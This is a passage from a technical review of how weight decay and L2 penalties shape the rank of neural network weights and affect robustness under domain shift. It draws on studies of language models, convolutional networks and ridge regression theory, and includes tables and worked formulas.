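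*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports a much weaker effect in larger models. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, with eleven values of λ from 0 to 1.0. Each layer splits the model's 2,048 dimensions between 16 attention heads, so each head's query-key and value-projection products have rank at most 128 regardless of λ. At λ = 0.1, both products stayed close to this limit. At λ = 1.0, the pseudo-rank of the query-key product fell by about half, but the value-projection product was still nearly full rank.

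In Llama-2 models trained with λ up to 10, the rank of the value-projection product barely changed until λ reached 1.0. Above that, the rank collapsed and performance dropped sharply. The nuclear-norm argument applies equally to both products, so it doesn't explain why one is so much more sensitive than the other.

Both studies use pseudo-rank, so the choice of measure can't explain why they disagree about λ = 0.1. Short training probably doesn't explain it either, because the fully trained public version of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on over a hundred times as much text as the study's OLMo runs, also has nearly full-rank attention products. Weight decay did have limited time to act in those runs, which used 30 billion tokens, or about 14,300 steps. With their learning-rate schedule, a weight that received no gradient would end training at about 73% of its starting value with λ = 0.1, compared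 with about 4% with λ = 1.0.

Models trained on 210 billion tokens had somewhat lower rank at λ = 0.1 than either the short runs or the public model. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the learning-rate schedule, which held the rate constant for much of the run instead of lowering it gradually. If so, models with the same λ can differ in rank because of a setting unrelated to regularisation.

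### Does lower rank help on familiar data?

Kobayashi and colleagues report that the pressure towards low rank can hurt performance. They tested this by varying λ separately in the attention layers and in the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. The table gives some of their results as perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

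| λ in feed-forward layers | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

In every row, some decay in the attention layers helped and more hurt, but the differences are small. Raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity by about 0.4, several times as much as any change in attention decay. Most of the benefit of weight decay therefore came from layers with a non-linear function between their matrices, where the nuclear-norm equivalence doesn't hold. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reducing the rank of a trained language model's attention matrices mostly hurt the model, while reducing the rank of its feed-forward matrices improved its reasoning.

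The plasticity study found that the best λ depends on how long training lasts and whether the model is then fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task). With 20 training tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest at λ between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. With 140 tokens per parameter, the default of 0.1 gave a lower loss (2.609) than 0.3 (2.621) or 1.0 (2.706). After fine-tuning, however, the models with more decay did better. On six reasoning datasets, the best λ was 1.0 for the shorter runs and 0.3 for the longer one. Gains were similar on language-understanding tasks and a safety task.

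The researchers suggest that a lower-rank query-key product might keep a model from fitting noise in its first training set, and so help it learn new tasks. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. Stronger weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and made it easier for a linear classifier to detect sentiment and topic from the model's activations. Any of these changes could account for the gains.

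Even if rank is responsible, fine-tuning gives the model labelled examples from the new task, which a model facing domain shift usually doesn't have. A network that learns quickly from a new hospital's labelled scans could still misread those scans before seeing any labels.

### A direct penalty on the nuclear norm

Andriianov and colleagues penalise the nuclear norm of each matrix, a method called spectral weight decay. Their results give an idea of how much further rank can be reduced than under ordinary decay. In a language model with 257 million parameters, a spectral coefficient of 0.7 cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, while validation loss rose by 1.10%.

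They also compared the two kinds of decay by compressing the trained models. Two thin matrices can replace a large one if its rank is low enough. A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix holds about 1.64 million numbers, and two thin matrices of rank r hold 2,560r, so the replacement saves space only if r is below 640. A moderate reduction in rank therefore gives little or no compression.

Andriianov and colleagues compressed models with 500 million parameters, allowing the validation loss to rise to at most 4% above that of the best uncompressed model. Within that limit, they could make the model trained with spectral decay 1.89 times smaller, but the one trained with standard decay only 1.14 times smaller. Standard decay had left so many directions in use that removing them soon damaged the model. On a GPU, the compressed models ran 1.18 and 1.01 times as fast as the uncompressed one, respectively.

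The optimiser also affects effective rank. When every optimiser used an ordinary decay coefficient of 0.1, Muon and SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, produced higher effective ranks than the others. Under Muon, even spectral decay lowered rank only with a large increase in validation loss.

Lowering the rank after the main training run is also hard. Andriianov and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters using standard decay, then applied spectral decay for another 1,000 steps. Effective rank fell by 15.9%, but validation loss rose by 2.46%. Someone who wants a low-rank network probably has to train for it from the beginning.

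### Low rank and wrong labels

Andriianov and colleagues also tested whether low rank protects a network against wrong labels. They replaced between 10% and 60% of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on test data with correct labels. They trained a fully connected network and a recurrent one (a GRU, which read each image row by row) on 3,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify text, and applied both penalties to the change from its pretrained weights. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, with 60% of the training labels replaced.

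| Network and data | No decay | L2 | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 45.7 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| GRU, MNIST | 51.7 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| BERT, AG News | 44.1 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| BERT, DBpedia | 73.7 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 41.0 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 29.8 | 38.6 | 42.8 |

On MNIST, ordinary weight decay gave essentially no protection, even though Andriianov and colleagues tuned its strength separately for each noise level. Spectral decay raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points. For BERT, most of the gain came from keeping the weights near their pretrained values, which the L2 penalty also did. The nuclear norm added 1 to 5 points.

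These results are not evidence about domain shift, even though the training labels differ from the test labels. The training and test images come from the same distribution, and random errors don't change which label is most likely for a given image. With 60% of the labels replaced, about 40% of the images of a handwritten 3 keep the label 3, plus any that are randomly assigned it again, while each wrong label gets less than 7%. The best possible classifier for the noisy training data is therefore also the best for the clean test data.

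In the most troublesome kinds of domain shift, the training data support a rule that later fails, or don't determine what to do with the new inputs at all. Random label errors follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. That takes many weak directions, which a nuclear-norm penalty removes first. But if every cow in the training set stands on grass, the background is a strong and consistent pattern that may need only one direction, so the penalty's success against random labels is no reason to expect it to remove the background pattern.

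### The data also determine the rank

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which networks learned from either true or entirely random labels. The middle layers had much lower rank when the labels were true, even without weight decay. A likely reason is that examples of the same class share structure, so a few directions are enough for many examples. Low rank in a trained network may therefore come largely from the task, with weight decay strengthening an existing tendency.

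Regression tasks, where the network predicts numbers instead of classes, give similar results. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained ResNet-18 on 50,000 images from a driving simulator to predict speed and steering angle. With λ = 0.005, the activations in the upper layers collapsed almost entirely onto two directions, matching the two numbers the network had to predict. In another task, which had four closely related targets, the upper layers collapsed to about one direction.

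Rangamani and Unal also trained the driving network with λ = 0, 0.00005 and 0.0005. The weight matrices generally had higher stable rank than at λ = 0.005, and the activations did not collapse in the same way. These networks still reached low training and test loss, so the task did not require low-rank weights. Stable rank does not reliably show how many directions a layer has discarded, as the second matrix in the earlier table shows, but here the activation measurements are consistent with it.

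Too much weight decay harms the network. On synthetic data, Rangamani and Unal found that λ = 0.001 was enough to make small fully connected networks predict worse, although 0.005 suited the driving network. The thesis on loss landscapes covers λ from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16 trained with SGD, and from 0 to 10 for an image generator, a speech recogniser and a small language model trained with AdamW. Rank fell as λ rose in all four. Moderate decay could improve performance, but too much made the weight norms collapse towards zero.

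This collapse doesn't show up in effective rank, which stays the same when a whole matrix shrinks. The thesis plots the entropy of the singular values divided by their number, instead of the exponential of the entropy that defines effective rank. On this scale, halving the effective rank from 100 to 50 appears as a drop of only 15%, so the plots understate the changes. In its results, lower rank goes with better generalisation only very roughly, and performance collapses when the rank gets too low.

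### What follows for default weight decay

Default weight decay does not produce low rank in the OLMo models at λ = 0.1, at least in their attention products. It is more likely to do so in image classifiers trained with SGD, where decay clearly lowers the measured rank, though how low depends on the threshold and the other training settings. Because λ alone doesn't determine a network's singular values, checking whether a particular network has low rank requires measuring them.

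Even with λ ten times larger, the claim doesn't hold for language models in general. In OLMo-2-1B, the increase barely changed the value-projection products, and each head's query-key product still had roughly 64 directions, when a domain-specific pattern may need only one. In the longer training runs, the same increase raised validation loss by 3.7%.

The argument also holds only if the unused directions are gone, but the measurements mostly show that they are weak. In the thesis, performance stayed close to that of the full network when the smaller half of the singular values was removed from every matrix except the last, so those directions contributed little on data like the training data. The network still responds to them, though, as long as their singular values aren't zero, and a shifted input may vary far more along them than any training example did.

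## Does weight decay remove sensitivity to input directions absent from the training data?

Under ordinary gradient descent, weight decay removes a network's response to input directions that never varied in training, if training lasts long enough. This is the strongest argument for relying on L2 regularisation under domain shift. A short formula gives the share of the response that remains after any number of steps.

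### Why training leaves some weights unchanged

In the network that learns from greyscale photographs stored in a colour format, a first-layer neuron might start with random weights of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2 on the red, green and blue values of one pixel. Those three values are equal in every training photograph, so their weights always have the same gradient. If training raises one weight by 0.3, it raises all three by 0.3, to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Training therefore adapts the sum of the weights, which determines the response to grey, to the data. The differences between the weights determine the response to colour and are still random, so the network's reaction to its first colour photograph is random too.

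The same reasoning works for any missing direction. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w, the gradient from one training example is a number times the input x, so every update is a sum of multiples of training inputs and lies in their span. The part of w perpendicular to the span, written ŵ, receives nothing from the data. L2 regularisation multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after T steps

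ŵ(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T ŵ(0).

Krogh and Hertz obtained this result for linear networks, and Melamed and colleagues use it for two-layer ReLU networks. The argument also holds for deeper networks, because the later layers affect only the number that multiplies x. Once ŵ has shrunk to zero for every neuron in the first layer, the input's component in the new direction has no effect on the later layers.

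The condition is stricter for convolutional layers, because they apply the same weights to every patch of an image. A direction is absent from such a layer's training data only if it is absent from every patch. Colour meets this condition when all the training photographs are greyscale, but a corner pixel that is always black does not, because the weights that process it also process the middle of the image.

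### How large the response is without decay

Melamed and colleagues prove that a trained network can still respond strongly to input directions absent from the training data. Their network has d inputs, m ReLU neurons and one output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The first-layer weights start with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Training changes only these weights, and each second-layer weight stays fixed at ±1/√m. The training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ.

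Take an input on that subspace that activates k of the neurons. In the steepest direction perpendicular to the subspace, the slope of the output is at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. The bound contains nothing about the length of training or the number of examples, so more data of the same kind would not help.

For example, if half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are missing, the slope is at least 0.35. An input with 4,096 coordinates of size about 1 has a length of about 64. If the network's output for that input is 1, moving the input by about 2.8 would bring the output to zero, provided the slope stayed the same. The slope may change, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves.

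A second theorem deals with this problem by constructing a perturbation that is certain to work. In a space with many unused dimensions, the random leftovers ŵ of different neurons are almost perpendicular to each other. It is therefore possible to add up the leftovers of all neurons with a negative output weight, subtract those of all neurons with a positive one, and move the input along the result. This raises the input to every negative neuron without raising the input to any positive one, so the output falls. Moving the opposite way makes it rise. One line thus serves to flip the predicted class of any input on the subspace, and only the distance varies. With high probability, the distance needed is at most

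8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the output and k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x).

If the missing dimensions and the useful neurons each make up a constant share of the total, this distance grows only with the output. The length of a typical input grows with √d, so the perturbation is relatively small only when d is very large. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). With d = 4,096, this allows at most 10 neurons, even if the data use hardly any dimensions. If a quarter of those neurons are useful, the bound on the distance is about 47 times the output, while a typical input has a length of 64. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. The slope theorem has no such condition, so it is the better guide to networks of ordinary width.

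### How long decay takes

With L2 regularisation, the slope perpendicular to the data is at most

(1 − ηλ)^T · √(2kℓ / (md)),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Apart from the first factor, this is just twice the lower bound for a network without decay. Melamed and colleagues also give a threshold: if (1 − ηλ)^T is at most 1/√(2d), the slope is at most 1/√d. To change the output by 1 at that slope, an input with coordinates of size about 1 would have to move by roughly its own length.

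They do not evaluate the factor for realistic training runs, so these figures are illustrative calculations from the formula. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and λ of 0.1, ηλ is 0.00003, and about 5% of the original leftover remains after 100,000 steps. If the rest of the network is unchanged, a shift in a new direction would then have to be 20 times as large to have the same effect. For d = 4,096, the leftover reaches the threshold of about 1.1% after about 150,000 steps at a constant learning rate. It takes longer if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does.

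In short fine-tuning runs, by contrast, weight decay can leave almost all of the leftover in place. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, so ηλ started at 0.0000001. After 1,000 steps at that rate, 99.99% of the leftover would remain, and reaching the threshold for d = 4,096 would take about 45 million steps. Projecting the missing directions out of the weights would remove the leftover at once. A fine-tuned model also starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the leftover is its earlier response to those directions, which may be useful or harmful.

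The learning rate therefore matters as much as λ for directions missing from the data, even if it doesn't affect where the other weights settle.

### Experiments with small datasets

Melamed and colleagues tested L2 regularisation on two toy datasets: seven points on a diagonal line in a plane, and 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. Without regularisation, the boundary between the two classes passed close to the points in the direction in which the data didn't vary. With an L2 penalty, the boundary was much further away, and in some runs it was almost perpendicular to the line or grid. They trained all layers, so the effect doesn't depend on the fixed second layer that the theorems assume. A five-layer network gave a similar result.

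They also ran a larger test on MNIST, varying the size of the starting weights instead of the penalty. They projected the digits onto 32 of their 784 dimensions, trained three-layer networks, and measured how far an attacker had to move each of 200 points to change its predicted class. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made attacks outside the 32 dimensions harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within them.

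This is indirect evidence for weight decay, since shrinking ŵ during training has the same effect on the missing directions as starting with a smaller ŵ. But decay also shrinks the weights that the data support, and this experiment doesn't show what happens to those weights.

The projection was necessary because real images lie only approximately on a subspace. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions do. Many of the other directions have a small but non-zero variance. Along these, fitting the data works against the decay, so the formula no longer applies exactly.

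### Boundaries that tilt to fit the data

Fitting the data, like random starting weights, can make a classifier sensitive to a direction in which the data hardly vary. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains how fitting does this in linear classifiers, where the boundary between two classes is flat.

Suppose one cluster of points lies to the left of another on a horizontal line. A vertical boundary halfway between them separates them and is far from both. If the boundary pivots around the halfway point until it is nearly horizontal, it still classifies every point correctly. But it passes just above one cluster and just below the other, so a tiny vertical shift can move a point across it.

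If the points have a little vertical variance, tilting the boundary changes very few classifications. For normally distributed points with a horizontal variance of 1 and a vertical variance of one millionth, changing the tilt from 9° to 81° alters the predicted class of only 0.2% of them, so test accuracy would hardly differ.

Training may tilt the boundary in order to capture a few noisy points that would otherwise be on the wrong side. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain why an L2 penalty counteracts this. The score of an input is its distance from the boundary times the length of the weight vector. When that length is large, the usual losses penalise almost nothing except misclassified points, so training tilts the boundary to reach them. When the length is small, the losses penalise every point according to its distance, and training does best by keeping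 the boundary far from the data on average. With classes of equal size, that average distance is

½ D cos θ,

where D is the distance between the centres of the two classes and θ is the tilt. A strong L2 penalty keeps the weight vector short and therefore pushes θ towards zero.

In their earlier work, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The tilt rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to about 83° with the weakest. By the formula, this makes the average distance to the boundary eight times smaller. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength, so the setting with the best accuracy on familiar data did not keep the boundary furthest away.

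The boundary never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary, because tilting that way would not have captured any more training points. Sensitivity to those directions therefore comes from the starting weights, while tilting explains sensitivity to directions with little variance. An L2 penalty acts against both, but smaller starting weights would not stop the boundary from tilting to fit noisy points.

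The protection also depends on how the inputs are scaled, because an L2 penalty limits sensitivity only in the coordinates that the classifier receives. Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment after whitening the images, a common preprocessing step that gives the data equal variance in every direction. Whitening greatly magnifies directions that had almost no variance, so a small weight on such a direction after whitening corresponds to a huge weight on the original pixels. The penalty still kept the whitened weights small, and test error was only 1.5%. But the tilt in the original pixel space was practically 90°, and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance could flip the predicted class.

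For neural networks, the evidence is weaker. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits with weight decay of λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. The higher value lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and an attacker had to make larger changes to the image to alter the prediction. But in their experience, weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear.

### What changes under Adam

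The span argument holds only if each update is a linear combination of training inputs. Adam violates this condition because it divides each weight's gradient by a different number.

Suppose a linear model has one training example, the input (3, 1) with target 1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1) and ends at (0.3, 0.1), so the input (1, −3), which is perpendicular to the training input, still gives an output of zero. Adam scales the two weights' gradients to the same size, so both weights grow equally and end at (0.25, 0.25). This fits the training example just as well, but the input (1, −3) now gives −0.5, when it gave zero before training.

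Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove a general version of this result for linear models trained without weight decay. Gradient descent started at zero keeps the weights in the span of the training inputs, so it finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the only solution in that span. If the data satisfy a certain condition, Adam instead converges to a solution in which all the non-zero weights have the same size.

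The result for gradient descent still holds in some cases under AdamW. In a fully connected first layer, the weights on a pixel that is always black have no gradient from the data, so AdamW only shrinks them. In the greyscale example, the weights on a pixel's red, green and blue values have identical gradients throughout training. AdamW divides all three gradients by the same number, so the differences between the weights shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, as before. But if preprocessing scales the three colours differently, the gradients differ too, and Adam's updates leave the span of the training inputs.

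In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep some of a language model's weight matrices within a chosen subspace. AdamW's division would have made the weights drift out of it, so they modified the optimiser to use one divisor for each row of a matrix. However, they also state that if the gradients of a weight matrix stay in a fixed subspace, ordinary AdamW's updates approach that subspace over time, and decay then brings the weights there too, wherever they started.

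This result doesn't contradict the example with two weights, which has no decay and ignores the small constant in Adam's divisor. Once the gradients are much smaller than that constant, the updates return to the span, though noise from small batches may prevent this in practice. The result also describes the limit of long training, whereas the formula for gradient descent gives the leftover after any number of steps. For a model trained with AdamW, (1 − ηλ)^T therefore gives the share of the starting weights that decay alone would leave, but it doesn't reliably bound the response to new directions.

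### When ignoring a new direction is wrong

A network that ignores a new direction gives the right answer only if that direction is irrelevant to the task. The greyscale network should ignore colour if it has to recognise letters, but not if it has to judge whether a tomato is ripe. Colour is then the best evidence in the new photographs, and a network with perfect decay does not use it.

Suppose a shift of one unit in a direction absent from the training data should change the output by b, but a network trained without decay changes its output by a random amount with mean 0 and variance s². The expected squared error caused by the shift is b² + s². If decay removes the network's response to this direction completely, the error falls to b². That is zero if the direction is irrelevant, but if b is 1 and s is 0.35, the error falls only from 1.12 to 1.

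A model can also ignore unfamiliar features and still use the familiar ones incorrectly. Wilson and colleagues constructed a dataset in which one feature always equals the label, two are constant, and the others each appear in only one example. A new example therefore has features that never occurred in training, and both gradient descent and Adam give those features zero weight. When most training examples are positive, gradient descent still classifies every new example correctly, but Adam labels them all positive because it gives the constant features as much weight as the informative one.

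Trained networks often respond much less to unusual inputs. Kang and colleagues compared models on eight datasets of images and text, using three loss functions and several types of shift, such as noise, sketches instead of photographs, and reviews by different users. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the models' outputs generally came to a constant. This constant was close to the best output a model could give without using its input. For a classifier, that is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a model trained on squared error it is the average label.

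Low-rank weights are central to Kang and colleagues' explanation. In the networks they examined, the activations from training inputs lay mostly in the few directions that the next weight matrix passes on most strongly. Activations from unusual inputs overlapped less with those directions, so they weakened from layer to layer. The output then depended mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds, which produced roughly the best constant output. Kang and colleagues support this with a theorem on deep ReLU networks trained by gradient flow. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each weight matrix comes close to rank one, and an input whose activations miss that single direction in any layer produces only a small output.

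The theorem involves no explicit weight decay, since gradient flow on this type of loss already favours small weights. The experiments don't show that weight decay makes predictions move towards a constant either. Kang and colleagues report using no weight decay for three of the datasets (photographs of household objects, skin lesions and faces), and the predictions of models trained on them still did so.

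Adversarial changes to MNIST digits were an exception, because they made the activations larger and moved the outputs away from the constant. Scattered noisy pixels had the same effect on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A shift in a direction that the network has learned to use can therefore strengthen its response, and the decay of unused weights does not affect this.

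Even when the output does become constant, it is no more accurate than a guess made without looking at the input. But engineers can choose a training target that makes the constant output lead to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict the reward for each possible decision: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class earns an average reward of −3.5, so a model that predicts these averages will abstain. On four image datasets, these models abstained more often as the shift grew. They earned about as much reward as standard classifiers on familiar images and increasingly more on shifted ones, where the standard classifiers still named a class almost every time.

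## What does linear theory say about L2 penalties when the test distribution changes?

Even in ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty), the penalty can lower or raise the error after a shift. It shrinks coefficients most along directions in which the training inputs varied little. This helps if those coefficients were mostly noise, but hurts if they reflected real relationships and the test inputs vary more along those directions. Both effects can be calculated exactly for ridge regression.

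### How much of each coefficient survives

Suppose the inputs vary independently along perpendicular directions. Take one direction with training variance s and true coefficient β. With plenty of data, ridge regression chooses the coefficient w that minimises

½ s(w − β)² + ½ λw².

Setting the slope to zero gives

w = β · s/(s + λ).

With λ = 0.1, a strong direction with variance s = 1 keeps 91% of its coefficient, while a weak direction with s = 0.01 keeps only 9%. If the true coefficient in the weak direction is 1, this shrinkage adds only 0.01 × 0.91² ≈ 0.008 to the mean squared error on data from the training distribution. But if the variance along that direction rises to 1 after a shift, the same shrinkage adds 0.83.

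The penalty looks better when the labels contain noise. With n training examples and label noise of variance σ², the unpenalised coefficient has variance σ²/(ns), which is largest in weak directions. Ridge regression multiplies the signal and the noise in this coefficient by the same factor, s/(s + λ). The table gives the expected squared error from the weak direction after its variance rises to 1, with σ² = 1.

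| Training examples | True weak coefficient | No penalty | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

With 100 examples, the penalty helps even if the coefficient is real, because the unpenalised estimate is so noisy. With 10,000 examples and a real coefficient, the penalty makes the error about 80 times larger.

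For a single direction, the best λ is σ²/(nβ²). With σ = 1 and β = 1, that is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000. The test variance multiplies the whole error, so it does not change which λ is best.

Patil and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the true coefficients are random and have the same expected size in every direction, the best λ is φ/SNR, where φ is the number of features per training example and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This value stays the same however the input variances change, so a λ tuned on held-out training data would still be the best value after the shift.

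Patil and colleagues add that real coefficients rarely fit this assumption. When some are large and others small, each direction has its own best λ, so any single value is a compromise. A shift changes how much each direction matters, and therefore which single λ is best.

### Shifts that leave the label unchanged

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, argues for penalising all directions equally when nobody knows how the inputs will shift. The theory covers input changes that don't affect the correct label, such as sensor noise or a different stain on a tissue sample. Drift is the mean squared distance that such a change moves the model's internal representation of the input.

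In the linear version, training without a penalty would give the weights v. The penalty is λwᵀΣ′w, where the matrix Σ′ sets how strongly it acts on each direction. Minimising ½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ′w gives

w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹ v.

An equal penalty has Σ′ = cI, with c a positive number. It divides every weight by 1 + 2λc, so the drift falls from its original value D₀ to

D₀/(1 + 2λc)².

This is the ridge formula for s = 1, with 2λc in place of λ.

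Suppose v is (1, 1) and the inputs shift along the second axis with variance 1, so the drift starts at 1. With λ = 0.5 and c = 1, the equal penalty halves both weights and reduces the drift to 0.25. Putting the whole penalty on the second axis, at double strength, reduces the drift to 0.11 and leaves the first weight unchanged. If the whole penalty falls on the first axis, the drift stays at 1 however large λ is. Rajput proves that a growing penalty is guaranteed to remove drift only if the penalty covers every direction in which the inputs shift.

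An L2 penalty therefore has an advantage over a constraint aimed at the wrong directions. But low drift does not imply low error, since a model whose weights are all zero has no drift and is useless. In Rajput's linear setting, the equal penalty shrinks the response to useful directions and the response to the shift by the same factor. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output would therefore make the same decisions with or without the penalty, before and after the shift. The penalty can change those decisions only if the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. It can then help if the harmful shift lies along directions that varied little in training.

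Rajput also tested linear models on data with added noise in a known set of directions. The table compares no penalty, an equal penalty in every direction, a penalty matched to the noise directions and a penalty aimed at the wrong directions. The ridge row gives mean squared error and the logistic rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Model and data | No penalty | Equal | Matched | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
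| Ridge regression, synthetic data | 0.553 | 0.409 | 0.101 | 0.529 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 79.1 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression, Fashion-MNIST | 66.4 | 72.7 | 81.6 | 72.9 |

The equal penalty achieved 32% to 41% of the improvement from the matched penalty, which used the true noise directions. In logistic regression, the wrong penalty did about as well as the equal one, so covering the noise directions can't be the only reason the equal penalty helped there.

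Rajput's theory excludes shifts that change the label, and Rajput warns that under such shifts an equal penalty can shrink useful signal. When the shifting direction is correlated with the label, even the best possible predictor has some drift. For neural networks whose response to the input is far from linear, Rajput calls weight decay only a "heuristic cousin" of the equal penalty.

### A guarantee against small shifts

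L2 penalties also come with a guarantee about error, as long as the shift is small and the labels stay the same. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, prove that ridge regression minimises the worst-case error over a precise set of shifts. (Tikhonov regularisation is another name for an L2 penalty.) Each training input may move in random directions, provided that its average position stays the same and the mean squared distance over all inputs is at most ρ. For coefficients b, the worst mean squared error that such moves can cause is

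MSE(b) + ρ‖b‖²,

where MSE(b) is the error on the original data.

Suppose a linear model with weights b has error r on an example. Shifting the input by Δ changes the error to r − b·Δ, whose square is r² − 2r(b·Δ) + (b·Δ)². The middle term averages to zero because Δ averages to zero. The last term is at most ‖b‖²‖Δ‖², and it reaches this limit when Δ is parallel to b. The most damaging shift of a given size is therefore along the combination of features that the model uses most.

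Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives the lowest possible worst-case error when inputs move by a mean squared distance of 0.1. This shift is small for inputs with 100 features of variance 1, because a typical input has a length of 10 and a typical move has a length of about 0.3.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, drop the condition that each input's average position stays the same. They consider all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance measures the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, with a cost that grows with how far each point travels. For a budget δ on the mean squared distance, the worst-case error is

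(√MSE(b) + √δ ‖b‖)².

The worst-case error is larger because each input can now move in the direction that increases its existing error. For example, with an MSE of 1, a coefficient vector b of length 2 and a budget of 0.01, the worst case is 1.44, compared with 1.04 for zero-mean moves. Blanchet and colleagues prove similar results for logistic regression and support vector machines, where the worst-case loss equals the average training loss plus a multiple of ‖b‖. These penalties use the norm, whereas ordinary L2 regularisation uses its square.

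All these results assume that the inputs change while their labels stay fixed. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, describe the usual penalised models as the special case in which the transport distance between different labels is infinite. This assumption explains how ridge regression can have a robustness guarantee and still fail in the weak-direction example. If the true coefficient along the weak direction is zero, extra variance in that direction does not change the labels, and the guarantee covers the shift when λ is large enough. If the coefficient is nonzero, the labels vary more too, so the shift falls outside the guarantee for every λ.

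Weight decay is less closely linked to robustness in neural networks than in linear models. Gao and Chen (2017) show in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that, for many losses, protecting against small Wasserstein shifts is roughly equivalent to penalising the slope of the loss with respect to the input. In a linear model, this slope is proportional to the norm of the weights. In a network, it also depends on the input and how the layers combine, so two networks with the same sum of squared weights can have very different slopes.

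### When the best penalty is negative

A negative λ makes the factor s/(s + λ) larger than one, so ridge regression enlarges the coefficient instead of shrinking it. With s = 1 and λ = −0.1, the coefficient grows by 11%. Patil and colleagues work out when a negative λ lowers the error after a shift.

If only the input distribution changes and there are fewer features than training examples, the best penalty strength λ is never negative. With more features than examples, the best λ can be negative, because fitting the data already shrinks the coefficients. If there are 1.5 features per example and the training inputs vary equally in all directions, their span covers only two thirds of the dimensions. The minimum-norm solution lies in that span, so on average it recovers only two thirds of each true coefficient. It also adds small errors in all directions.

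If the test inputs vary mainly along directions with large true coefficients, the lost third can add more to the test error than the scattered errors do. A negative λ then helps by scaling the solution up. Patil and colleagues find this in a simulation with 1.5 features per example and little label noise. More label noise makes their condition for a negative λ harder to satisfy. If the test inputs vary equally in all directions, the best λ is never negative.

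When the relation between input and label changes, a negative λ can be best even with few features. If every true coefficient doubles after training, the ideal factor is 2, which requires λ = −0.5 when s = 1 and there is plenty of data. If every coefficient halves instead, the ideal λ is 1. The training data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty.

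Patil and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict the numerical value of handwritten digits in MNIST, and removed some digits from the test data. The best λ was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 without the 4s, 0.00 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. The best λ for the original distribution was therefore too large for each shifted test.

### When more training data makes the error worse

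Tuning λ on data from the original distribution can also make the error after a shift grow as the amount of training data increases. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) derive the exact error of ridge regression when the true coefficients change, in the limit of many features and examples. They use "concept shift" for what Patil and colleagues call regression shift. They set λ to the best value for the original distribution, which an engineer could approximate without labels from the new one.

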